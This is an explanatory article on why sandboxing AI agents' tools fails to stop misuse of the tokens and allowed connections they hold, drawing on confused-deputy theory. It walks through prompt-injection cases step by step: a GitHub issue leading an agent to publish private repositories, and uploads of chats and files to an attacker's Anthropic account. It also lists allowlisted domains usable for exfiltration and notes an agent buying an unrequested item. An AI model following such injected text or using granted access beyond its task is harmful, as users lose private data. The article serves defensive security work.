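# Why sandboxing cannot stop the misuse of access granted to AI agents' tools

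## What does a sandbox around an agent's tool restrict?

A sandbox is a boundary that an operating system enforces around a running program. It limits the files the program can open, the other processes it can affect and the network addresses it can contact. Engineers have long used sandboxes for software they do not fully trust, and now use them for AI agents' tools. A sandbox protects the machine the tool runs on. It gives much less protection to the accounts the tool can reach over the network, because a tool with valid credentials can leak or destroy data there without leaving its sandbox.

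An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools. The model only produces text, so when it needs to read a mailbox or change a file, it writes the name of a tool and its arguments, and another program acts on them. A tool server is a program that offers an agent such actions on a service. Many tool servers, including one released by the code-hosting company GitHub (2025), use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to call tools.

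A tool server needs an access token to act on someone's account. The token is a credential that the remote service accepts as proof that the caller may act. It is tied to an account and a set of permissions, and any person or program that presents it can do what those permissions allow, whatever their reason.

Outsiders can exploit this mainly through prompt injection, in which the model reads an outsider's text as content and follows it as an instruction. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a direct form, where the person typing the prompt is the attacker, from an indirect one, where the attacker supplies an email, web page or document that the agent reads on someone else's behalf. The indirect form matters more here, since the user has done nothing wrong and may never see the text. The paper's example is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft Copilot through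 which an email with engineered text could make the assistant send out sensitive data with no action by the user. An agent can also do harm with no attacker present, by misreading a request.

### The path of one call

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in a software project on GitHub. The agent application sends the model this request and a list of the available tools. The model returns a call that names a tool, the project and its owner. The application may apply its own rules or ask the user to approve the call before passing it to the tool server. In this example, the server runs in a container, a kind of sandbox that gives a program its own file system. The server builds a request to GitHub's API (its interface for programs), attaches the token and opens a connection.

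A sandbox has the kernel, the core of the operating system, check each file a process tries to open and each connection it tries to make. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a paper on the sandboxes in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its agents, describes two mechanisms. The first controls reading, writing and access to sockets (the endpoints through which programs communicate), even for processes that run as administrator inside the sandbox. The second compares the IP address, port and protocol of outgoing traffic with an egress allowlist, the list of network destinations a sandboxed program may contact.

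The shell-command sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, filters by host name instead. A proxy outside the sandbox compares each requested host name with the list. Anthropic notes that by default this proxy does not decrypt the traffic, so nothing examines the contents. Neither kind of filter can distinguish a request to read an issue from a request to delete the whole project, because both are encrypted traffic to GitHub.

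GitHub then decrypts the request and checks the token. The permission a token needs depends on the request. For example, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repositories*, a fine-grained token needs read permission on repository metadata to list an organisation's repositories (the stores that hold each project's code). If the token is valid and has the required permission, GitHub normally carries out the request.

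None of the checks takes the user's purpose into account. GitHub receives the request and the token, but not the sentence the user typed. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that MCP does not inherently carry user context from the application to the tool server. The server therefore cannot determine which user started a request or why. The answer then goes back to the model, along with any hostile text that an outsider has written into the issues.

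### Permitted and assigned actions

The permitted actions, P, are everything that the sandbox, tools and tokens together allow the agent to do. The assigned actions, D, are the actions in P that the user or organisation has asked the agent to do. In the simplest case, where the agent has one tool server and no other way to run programs, an action is in P only if the server offers it, the sandbox lets its traffic out and the remote service accepts the token for it.

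A change to any of these changes P. For instance, GitHub's server has a read-only switch that removes every tool that modifies anything, and in January 2026 it gained a filter that chooses which tools to offer based on the token's permissions (GitHub, 2026).

A sandbox that works perfectly keeps the effects of the agent's calls within P, but not necessarily within D. Misuse is often an action in P but outside D, which means that the sandbox, the tool server and the remote service all allow it even though nobody asked for it. In 1988, Norm Hardy described an early example of a related problem, in which a compiler used its own right to write to certain files on behalf of a user who lacked that right.

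Real sandboxes do not fully provide even the first guarantee. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists kernel flaws that lead to escape among the risks that remain after its mandatory controls are applied. But escape is a separate problem, and the argument here holds even if the sandbox is flawless.

An administrator can sometimes draw the boundary tightly enough that P and D nearly coincide, but D changes with each request, while a sandbox's rules concern files and addresses. *SkillScope* (2026) studies this problem in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for some kind of work. In one of its examples, a skill collects local files that contain secret keys and sends a report to an outside destination, though the user's task called for neither. Whether a given action by a skill is legitimate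 or excessive can depend on the task.

*SkillScope* defines an action as excess privilege if it falls outside the authority that the user's prompt grants, or if the task does not need it. The kernel cannot apply this test because it does not have the prompt. An allowlist also cannot separate public issues from private code when the same address serves both.

### A GitHub server in a container

GitHub's own tool server is a good test case because its documentation specifies what each tool needs. For version 1.4.0, GitHub (2026) gives a command that starts the server in a Docker container, passes in the token as an environment variable and removes the container when the server exits. The command mounts no host files. It does not restrict outgoing connections, so suppose an administrator adds an egress allowlist that permits only GitHub's API.

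Suppose also that the token belongs to a developer with one public and one private repository, and that it has the `repo` scope. GitHub lists this scope as the requirement for most of the server's work on code, issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The developer asks the agent to sort the open issues in the public repository. An outsider wrote one of those issues and put a prompt injection in it, which the model follows.

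| Attempted action | Does the container stop it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Read the developer's SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other machines) | Yes | The container holds no host files |
| Install a program that keeps running on the developer's computer | Yes | Writes stay in the container, which Docker removes on exit |
| Send data to an unknown host | Yes | The host is not on the allowlist |
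| Copy private code into a public repository | No | Reading and writing both go to GitHub's API with a valid token |
| Delete a repository | No | The request goes to the same allowed host; only the token's permissions or GitHub's own rules can block it |

The copying takes two ordinary tool calls. `get_file_contents` reads a file from the private repository, and `push_files` writes it to the public one. The agent could also use a third tool to create a new repository as the destination, which is private by default but can be made public by setting one argument. GitHub lists the same `repo` scope for all three tools, so the token that lets the agent read a private file also lets it publish that file. Security researchers demonstrated a leak of this kind with GitHub's server in 2025. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that an injection can push data out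 through authorised channels, turning an "allowed" tool into a means of leakage.

GitHub's tool server has a tool that deletes a file but none that deletes a repository. An attack that deletes a repository therefore needs a different tool server, or a program inside the container that takes the token and calls the API itself. The token must also have sufficient permissions. According to *Delete a repository*, a script hugo697 shared on the automation platform Windmill, the caller needs admin access, a token issued through the authorisation standard OAuth needs a separate `delete_repo` scope, and an organisation can forbid its members to delete its repositories.

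The developer's token in this example has only the `repo` scope, so it would fail that test and GitHub would reject the request. The container plays no part in that rejection, since it would have let the request out. If the agent's token also had the extra scope, GitHub would delete the repository.

This set-up is also more favourable than many real ones, because the sandbox encloses the tool server. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. According to Anthropic's documentation, local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access, although Anthropic also offers the same sandboxing software for wrapping such a server separately. GitHub hosts a remote version of its server, which it describes as the easiest way to get started. In that version, the program that calls the API runs on GitHub's side, so a sandbox on the developer's laptop can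 restrict only the connection to it.

### What sandboxing does prevent

The first three rows of the table describe serious attacks, so containers are worth using despite the last two. Coding agents commonly run tools with all the permissions of the user who started them, so without a sandbox P includes most of what that user can do on the machine. According to NVIDIA's security team, an attacker who steals SSH keys can move on to other systems, one who obtains a remote shell can explore the machine directly, and one who can write to a shell's start-up file can have code run each time the user opens a terminal. The team considers it mandatory to limit outgoing connections, writes outside the working directory and writes to the agent's configuration files.

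Trend Micro's *Using Containers to Secure Your MCP Infrastructure* describes a test of a tool server that controls a web browser. The testers ran the server in a container and asked it for `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists user accounts. Trend Micro warns that without a container, anybody with access to the server could request sensitive files from the host.

File limits can also stop an attack when network limits fail, and vice versa. UT Austin's teaching slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* compare four defences against an attack that uses a comment in a proposed code change to instruct the agent to upload the user's SSH key. Restoring a saved checkpoint of the files doesn't help, because it can't undo the upload. A permission prompt helps if the user reads it. A file sandbox blocks the agent from reading the key, and a network sandbox blocks the upload.

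Anthropic recommends both kinds of sandbox because an agent that can write anywhere could tamper with the system to regain network access. The slides don't mention this reason.

Another advantage of a sandbox is that it does not have to recognise an attack. An application can examine a command before it starts but, as NVIDIA notes, loses control once that command launches another program. The operating system's rules apply to every process in the sandbox, regardless of why the model issued the command.

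A strict enough sandbox would prevent the leak and the deletion too. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex by default runs each task in a container with no access to the host's files or the network. If the container also holds no token and no private data, there is nothing to leak and no account to damage. An agent can write and test code there, but it can't sort issues on GitHub, because that requires network access and a token.

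The agent in the worked example did not need access to the private repository to sort public issues, and a token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak. To avoid such unnecessary access, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes deriving an agent's permissions from the developer's task and extending runtime checks to the tokens the agent holds for remote services. *Aletheia* (2026) tests for unnecessary permissions by running a coding task in a full sandbox and then in restricted ones, each with one permission removed, and checking whether the agent still completes the task.

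Such a test leaves in place the access that the task needs, and the claim that sandboxing cannot stop misuse is about that access. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar writes that sandboxing offers "no protection against abuse of the tools and credentials the agent actually needs".

The developer might ask the agent to publish one module from the private repository. To do this, the agent must be able to read private code and write to a public place. If it also publishes the neighbouring file, it uses the same tools, token and host, and the two calls differ only in the file name. The container's file and network rules cannot compare that name with the developer's request, but a broker that inspected each call before forwarding it could.

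## Is an AI agent with tools a confused deputy?

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its own authority for someone who is not entitled to it. Many writers on agent security apply the term to prompt injection, and the GitHub example seems to fit because an outsider who cannot read the private repository gets the agent to read it with the developer's token. The comparison explains why GitHub accepts the harmful request, but it is less helpful for finding a remedy. The original confused deputy was a compiler, and programmers can fix a compiler in a way that they cannot fix a language model.

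### The compiler at Tymshare

The name comes from a "nearly true story" that Hardy tells in *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Its operating system protected files much as Unix does. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and users who ran it could name a file where it would write optional debugging output.

Tymshare's engineers also wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used. They hard-coded the compiler to write these to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

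Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user who had learned this name gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file for writing because the compiler had the licence. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

Every component followed its rules. Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct until the engineers added the licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence. It was supposed to use the user's authority for the debugging file and the licence for the statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which one a request relied on.

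In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a keyless door that opens by itself for anyone deemed worthy. In their simplified version of the story, the compiler needs access to the billing file to record charges. They see the problem as the compiler's use of that access for the wrong purpose, not the access itself.

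### File names, hats and capabilities

An obvious repair is to have the compiler check the file name first. Hardy goes through the possible rules and finds a fault in each:

- The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output to them.
- It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to it might want output there.
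- It could refuse (SYSX)BILL alone, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

Tymshare instead added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use, before opening a file. The compiler could now open the debugging file on the user's authority, and a request for the billing file would fail. This solved the compiler's problem, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also held kinds of authority unrelated to files. The changes spread through the system, and by Hardy's last count, the condition for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

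Hardy's preferred solution was to use capabilities, which in operating-system security are unforgeable references that both name an object and authorise its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. It would write to each file using its capability and never handle a file name. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file and so could not pass one to the compiler.

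In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy one file to another, `cp foo.txt bar.txt` and `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. With `cp`, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) passes along the two file names, and `cp` must open the files itself. Because the user might type any name, `cp` needs access to every file the user can reach. With `cat`, the shell opens the two files and hands them over already open. `cat` needs no access to other files, although on ordinary Unix systems it can still open any file the user can.

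GitHub's tools resemble `cp`. The model supplies the owner, repository and file names as text, and the tool server attaches a token that works for all the developer's repositories. Anyone who can influence the text can influence which of those repositories the server uses the token to access.

### How far the comparison holds

The parts of Hardy's story correspond fairly closely to those of the GitHub leak.

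| At Tymshare | In the GitHub example |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The agent and the tool server that carries out its calls |
| The licence to write in SYSX | The token with the `repo` scope |
| The user who named the billing file | The outsider who wrote the issue |
| The file name given for debugging output | Text in the issue that leads the model to a private file and a public destination |
| The operating system, which checks the licence | GitHub, which checks the token |
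| Overwritten billing records | Private code in a public repository |

Unlike the Tymshare user, who ran the compiler, the outside attacker on GitHub runs nothing. The developer started the agent and has every right to read the private repository and write to the public one. The agent therefore has only one source of authority, the developer.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to describe this with two graphs. One shows who has passed authority to whom, and the other shows where information came from and where it can flow. The Tymshare user appears in the authority graph, while the outsider appears only in the information graph, as the source of some text that GitHub returned. Surapani and colleagues still count prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content borrows the human user's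 authority.

The outsider also controls more than the Tymshare user did. That user could choose only the file's name, and the compiler's code fixed what would happen to the file. An injected instruction can specify the operation, the target and the order of the calls, and the model has no separate input field that limits an outsider's text to one of these.

The most important difference is when somebody decides what an action is for. The compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could specify which capability each should use before any hostile user ran it. An agent has no such separate code. The model produces each call from everything it has read so far, including the outsider's text, so the attacker can influence what the call is for.

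### Who selects the capability?

If GitHub offered the kind of capabilities Hardy describes, the agent in the earlier example would receive one to read the private code and another to write to the public repository, so that it could publish the private module. If misled, the agent could use the same two capabilities to publish the neighbouring file.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, prove that this weakness is general. They use a small programming language in which an attacker's code and a more privileged deputy's code share some memory. A program is free of confused-deputy attacks, on their definition, if every memory location the attacker wants to change meets at least one of two conditions:

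- nothing the attacker does affects the value that ends up there; or
- the attacker could have written that value there directly, without the deputy.

Capabilities prevent the attack when the attacker has to supply the reference to the target, as at Tymshare, but not when the deputy already holds the capability and the attacker only influences its use. In one of the paper's examples, the deputy reads a value from a location the attacker can write to and copies it to one the attacker cannot. In another, the attacker controls only a true-or-false value, which determines whether the deputy writes 41 or 42 to a protected location.

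Capabilities stop every confused deputy attack if the deputy never holds a capability to anything that the attacker wants to change but cannot change directly. Rajani and colleagues say this restriction makes their language useless for almost any practical program. It would make an AI agent useless too, since the developer wants the agent to change things that outsiders cannot.

Some influence is also legitimate. A compiler that charges by the size of the program has to let the user's program affect the bill. Rajani and colleagues let the programmer "endorse" a piece of code, here the short piece that computes the bill, which exempts it from the definition. An agent that sorts issues should likewise let an outsider's text affect the label it chooses. But the programmer would then have to exempt a run of the whole model, and because the same run can also produce a call that copies private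 code, the exemption would cover the attack too.

Capabilities can still help if they are narrow and something other than the misled model selects them. A capability to read only the module that the developer named would protect the neighbouring file. In the `cat` example, the shell selects the capabilities by opening the two files in the user's command before `cat` starts. Similarly, an agent application could let the developer pick the file in a dialog.

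Semgrep, a code-security company, is more optimistic about capabilities in its post *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), which proposes that agents request them for each task. In its example, a user asks for a summary of the first-quarter reports, and the agent requests permission to read the reports folder for five minutes. One report contains an instruction to delete all files. The agent tries to obey, but the server refuses because the agent has no capability to delete anything.

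The defence works in this example because the agent made its request before it read the report. But in Semgrep's design the agent writes the request, including its stated purpose, so a misled agent could make a second request for the right to delete, with a plausible reason. The server grants only what its policy allows, so the protection would then depend on that policy, or on a person who reads the request, rather than on the capability.

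In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues that it is circular to let a model set the scope of its own tool calls, because an injection that corrupts a call can also corrupt its scope. The paper's example is a tool that changes the bank account that receives a merchant's earnings. An injection can make the model propose the attacker's account, but it cannot add that account to a list of verified accounts that the operator keeps outside the model's reach.

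*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that pass work to other agents, such as a legal assistant that summarises a confidential contract and hands the formatting to a second agent. It ties each capability to a purpose, and a monitor outside the model decides whether to allow each operation the model proposes that would move data, including emails and writes to the agent's memory.

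Issuing exact capabilities is easiest when someone knows the target in advance. If the developer asks the agent to fix the bug described in an issue, the agent has to read the issue to find out which files to change. The outsider's text then legitimately helps determine the target, and no component can issue exact capabilities until the model has read it. The application can set an outer limit, such as the files of the public repository, but the model chooses the target within it.

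### An "inherently confusable" deputy

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that a language model, unlike a classical confused deputy, cannot be fixed. The NCSC published the post on its blog in December 2025.

David C's argument starts from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in a database. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats the text as an instruction. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text it has received, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to give some text priority, or mark outside text as data, but David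 C regards these as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. The post therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks.

The post bases this argument on how models work and concludes, with some caution, that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. Models differ in how often they follow injected instructions, so calling them confused deputies does not mean they are all equally easy to mislead. The practical design advice still applies to a fairly resistant model. A designer should ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. If the answer is intolerable, the task may be a poor use of a language model.

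Mellafe Zuvic reaches a more hopeful conclusion by treating a different component as the deputy. In that paper, the model is an untrusted parser, and the deputy is the runtime, the ordinary software that carries out the model's calls. The runtime becomes confused when it checks only that a tool exists and that its arguments have the right format. Programmers can rewrite a runtime, just as they could rewrite Hardy's compiler. The two positions are compatible, since the model may remain confusable while the program that holds the token refuses some of the model's requests.

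The NCSC post also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This is close to switching hats. The rule would stop the leak in the GitHub example, because the outsider cannot read the private repository. It would also stop the agent from doing its job, since GitHub does not normally let outsiders label issues in other people's repositories. To get the issues sorted, the developer has to let the agent respond to the outsider's text with actions the outsider could not take alone.

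### A narrower definition

The NCSC post uses a wide definition of a confused deputy: an attacker coerces a system into doing something that benefits the attacker, typically by getting a privileged component to make a request on behalf of someone with fewer privileges. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, use a narrower one. They write R for the set of permissions, so that (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. A confused-deputy attack occurs when an agent, acting on the request of an authenticated user, accesses a resource for which

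(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R.

The agent has access that the user who gave the command lacks. Hardy's story fits this definition exactly, with the compiler in place of the agent.

The GitHub leak does not meet Siu and colleagues' first condition for a confused deputy, because the user is the developer, who has access to both repositories. They would classify the leak as indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction comes from a source that the system has not authenticated and the action does not serve the user's objective. The leak is a clear case of a confused deputy under the NCSC's wide definition, because the outsider has fewer privileges than the agent and benefits from what it does.

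The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Siu and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent can open it because it needs access for administrative work. If the agent complies, it is a confused deputy under their definition. This would be true even if the employee asked in good faith, not knowing that the salaries were confidential, because the formal conditions do not depend on anyone's intentions. The NCSC's definition does not clearly apply to that case, because there is no attacker and nobody has coerced the agent.

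The choice of definition affects which repair looks right. In the salary case, the agent should act with the employee's permissions instead of its own, and the database will then refuse. The same repair does nothing for the GitHub leak, because the agent is already acting with the developer's permissions. An organisation that adopted the narrow definition and made every agent act strictly as its user could truthfully say that it had eliminated confused deputies, and still lose its private code to an injected instruction. (The name has yet another use in the MCP documentation, for a flaw in how some proxy servers sign users in to outside services.)

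The formal framework may miss a violation that capabilities would prevent. Suppose a user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe's web page contains an instruction to use a particular one of the user's payment cards. Siu and colleagues call this a violation, because only the user should choose the card. Yet their combined formula allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the user's objective, and they say that this purchase does. The formula's separate condition on information flows might catch the violation, depending on how the permissions are set. If the user had given the assistant a capability to pay with one particular card, the web page could not have changed the choice.

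### Misled agents, malicious tool servers and mistakes

Even the wide definition covers only some of the ways an agent's access can do harm. It fits a misled agent well. In that case, the user and the tool server are honest, and an outsider without authority gets the agent to use its own. Hardy's analysis is most useful here because it focuses on how the program that holds the authority decides when to use it.

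A malicious tool server is a different problem from a confused deputy. Siu and colleagues describe a shopping agent that places a correct order through a tool whose code an attacker has altered. The tool sends the goods to the attacker's address and returns a false confirmation. The agent's request was correct and the tool worked as the attacker intended, so neither was confused about whose authority to use. Hardy calls this kind of program a Trojan horse, the "companion problem" of the confused deputy. The problem arises because a user who runs a program gives it authority that it can abuse.

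Capabilities limit the harm a Trojan horse can do by giving it less access. If `cat` had access only to the two open files, a malicious version could damage the copy but could not search the user's other documents. The shopping tool is harder to limit because it abuses the same authority it needs to place orders. Checking the agent's call would not help either, since the call was correct.

A malicious tool server can also use the agent as a confused deputy. MCP has a feature called sampling, which lets a tool server ask the user's application to run a prompt through the model. Semgrep points out that the MCP specification recommends human approval for these requests but does not require it. If the application approves them automatically, a malicious remote server can send a prompt that leads the model to call tools on the user's machine that the server could not reach itself.

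An agent can also misuse its access when there is no attacker. In another of Siu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the cooking assistant to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The recipe recommends a particular brand of pan, and the assistant adds a new skillet to the cart. The recipe did not instruct the assistant to buy one, and the user had authorised it to spend money only on food. In the terms used earlier, the purchase is in P but outside D. Siu and colleagues call this task drift and distinguish it from both the confused deputy and prompt injection.

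Hardy's concept does not explain this failure, because a confused deputy serves a second party with authority meant for something else, and here there is only the user, whom the agent misunderstood. Tracing whose text influenced the call would reveal no intruder. Some of the same controls still apply, because a check outside the model does not depend on why the model made a call. Mellafe Zuvic's list of verified accounts would block a payment to an unlisted account whether an injection or a misreading had caused it. A mistaken payment to a listed account would go through unless another rule, such as a limit on the amount, stopped it.

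## How does a sandboxed tool leak data through connections it is allowed to use?

An egress allowlist controls which servers a sandboxed program can contact, but not who can read the data it sends them. Many online services let anyone open an account, read a public page or receive a message, so an attacker can often collect stolen data from a service the agent needs for its work. Researchers demonstrated this on GitHub in May 2025 and in two Anthropic products between October 2025 and January 2026. In September 2025, the developer of a malicious email tool called postmark-mcp stole data from real users this way.

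### A private repository in a public pull request

The earlier example of a leak through GitHub's tool server closely follows *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a demonstration by Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents. The researchers used an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. They connected GitHub's official tool server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, with Claude 4 Opus as the model. They then posted an issue containing a prompt injection in the public repository, as any GitHub user could have done.

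The user asked the agent to look at the open issues in that repository. The agent then took three steps:

1. It read the public issues, including the one with the injection.
2. It read data from the private repositories.
3. It opened a pull request in the public repository that contained the private data.

The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. This was a demonstration on repositories that Invariant had prepared, not a theft. The one successful run that the company published shows that the attack can work, but the company gave no success rate.

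The developer's token authorised every step. By default, Claude Desktop also asks users to confirm each tool call, but Invariant notes that many choose "Always Allow".

As in the earlier example, a strict sandbox around the tool server would not have stopped the leak unless it blocked GitHub, and the agent needed GitHub to read the issues. The attacker could collect the data by opening the public pull request in a web browser.

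The tool server was GitHub's own, and nobody had tampered with it. Invariant argues that GitHub alone cannot fix the problem by patching the server, because the weakness lies in the whole agent system. That system combined private data, text from an outsider and a way to publish, a combination Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

Invariant's claim may be slightly too strong. GitHub records who wrote each issue, so its server could hide text written by people outside the project from the agent. But a developer who wants help with outsiders' bug reports would have to turn this filter off. Invariant instead recommends limiting the repositories an agent can use, for example to one per session.

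A security review of the server would not have helped either, since there was no malicious code to find. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes malware checks but still brings a poisoned README (a project's introductory file) into the model's context. Anthropic adds that if the text then leads an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised API call.

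### An allowed domain and the attacker's account

In Invariant's demonstration, the data stayed in the user's own GitHub account but became public. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way to send data to an attacker's private account through an address on the allowlist.

Claude can write and run code in a sandbox while it chats with a user. In October 2025, the default network setting for this sandbox was "Package managers only", which suggests that the code could contact only sites that supply software packages. But the first address on the list was `api.anthropic.com`, Anthropic's own API. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger's account of the attack, describes these steps:

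1. The user asks Claude to analyse a document that contains a prompt injection.
2. Claude retrieves the user's last conversation, using a feature that lets it search past chats, and saves it as a file in the sandbox.
3. Claude runs code that uploads the file to Anthropic's Files API, a storage service for developers, with an API key supplied by the attacker.

An API key gives access to a developer's account. Because the key belonged to the attacker, Anthropic stored the file in the attacker's account. The service accepts files of up to 30 MB, and an attacker could upload several. Rehberger's attack worked on the first attempt. Claude then refused the injected instructions for some time, until he revised them.

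In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor showed in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the same route worked in Cowork. In the demonstration, the user gives Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a Word file that looks like a skill but contains hidden instructions. When the user asks for an analysis based on this skill, Cowork uploads the largest file it can find to the attacker's Anthropic account. That file was a loan estimate, which included financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

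PromptArmor reports that no step required human approval. It ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a small model, but the larger Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records by the same route in another test with a different malicious document. Like Rehberger, PromptArmor demonstrated an attack and did not report any theft from real users.

The user had let the agent read the folder and run code, the allowlist let the code contact Anthropic's API, and the attacker's key authorised these uploads. Anthropic had kept the user's credentials outside Cowork's virtual machine so that nobody could steal them from there, but the attack did not need them, so narrowing the user's token would not have prevented it.

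### Why a domain is not a recipient

An allowlist limits which addresses a tool can send data to, but it doesn't control who can read the data after it arrives. All customers of Anthropic's API send their requests to `api.anthropic.com`, and the key in each request determines which customer's account stores an uploaded file. Cowork's proxy checked only the address against its allowlist, so it treated an upload to the attacker's account like any other call to Anthropic.

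Many other addresses that administrators commonly allow have the same problem. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives several examples.

| Allowed address | Why an agent might need it | How an attacker could receive data there |
|---|---|---|
| npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages | To install packages | Anyone with a free account can publish a package, and the attacker can download it |
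| GitHub | To download code | Anyone can create a public repository |
| Google Docs | To read an organisation's documents | The same address hosts Google Forms, including forms the attacker has made |
| Every address ending in `amazonaws.com` | To reach one storage area | The attacker can rent storage with an address that matches the pattern |

PromptArmor advises administrators to ask whether an attacker could supply the credentials used to write to a service. Asking this about Anthropic's API would have revealed the risk, but it would not be enough on GitHub, because Invariant's agent published the private data with the user's own token. An administrator also has to consider which places in the user's account other people can read.

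Allowlists still make attacks harder. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. In 24 of 25 attempts, the prompt led the agent to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. An allowlist without that address would have blocked the transfer, so the attacker would have needed an allowed service that could pass on the data.

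### Has Anthropic closed the gap?

Rehberger reported his attack on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. An hour later he was told that it was a model safety issue and out of scope. By 30 October, Anthropic had confirmed that such leaks were in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake. Data could still leak the same way when Cowork appeared in January. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported that Anthropic planned to update the virtual machine and change how the machine interacted with the API.

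In late May 2026, Anthropic said that a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine now intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers (extra fields in a request) that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The company attributes the discovery to an unnamed third party, but Willison (2026) identifies the incident as the Files API leak he had covered in January.

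The new check resembles Rehberger's suggestion that the sandbox should communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic placed it inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a request made by Cowork from one made by any other customer's program. The attacker's key is valid, and only the virtual machine has the information needed to detect that it does not belong there.

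Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly", but also that its custom proxy was the part that failed. Both descriptions are reasonable because the old proxy correctly enforced a rule that was too broad. InfoQ (2026) concludes that allowing a domain gives access to every function reachable through it.

Anthropic says it has closed this route in Cowork. It is less clear whether it has done so in its chat application, claude.ai, where Rehberger first found the problem. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes an attack by the company Oasis Security that began with a link to claude.ai. The link filled in a prompt containing invisible instructions. When the user submitted it, Claude searched past conversations for sensitive information and uploaded the results through the Files API.

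According to Luz, Anthropic fixed the problem of hidden instructions in the link, and the other problems were "currently being addressed". The article still had that wording after an update on 27 May 2026. The link fix removes one way to deliver an injection, but an attacker could use a document instead, as Rehberger did. Anthropic describes the new proxy only as part of Cowork.

The proxy also checks only traffic to Anthropic's API, and Rehberger had warned that other addresses on the default list might allow similar leaks. Anthropic can apply the remedy more easily to its own service because it issues the tokens and can specify which one the virtual machine should use. An agent that legitimately uses several GitHub accounts, for instance, would need a more complicated rule.

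Anthropic's help page for the chat application, *Create and edit files with Claude*, advises users to monitor Claude and stop it if it uses data unexpectedly. This is weak protection against an upload that takes one command. PromptArmor objects to similar advice for Cowork because ordinary office workers may not recognise a suspicious command.

Blocking all network access from the sandbox could have prevented Rehberger's upload, and Anthropic offers this option for the chat application. Anthropic claims on its help page that this eliminates the risk of a leak entirely, but also notes there that MCP connections continue to work whatever the sandbox's network setting. An agent connected to GitHub's tool server could therefore still publish a private file even if its code sandbox had no network access.

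Cowork could not block Anthropic's API, which the company says the product needs to function. Its virtual machine still limited the damage by letting Cowork read only the folder the user had selected.

### A hidden recipient in outgoing mail

The attacks on GitHub users and Claude users depended on misleading a model. The developer of postmark-mcp instead put the malicious instruction in the tool server's code, so the theft worked even when the model did what the user wanted.

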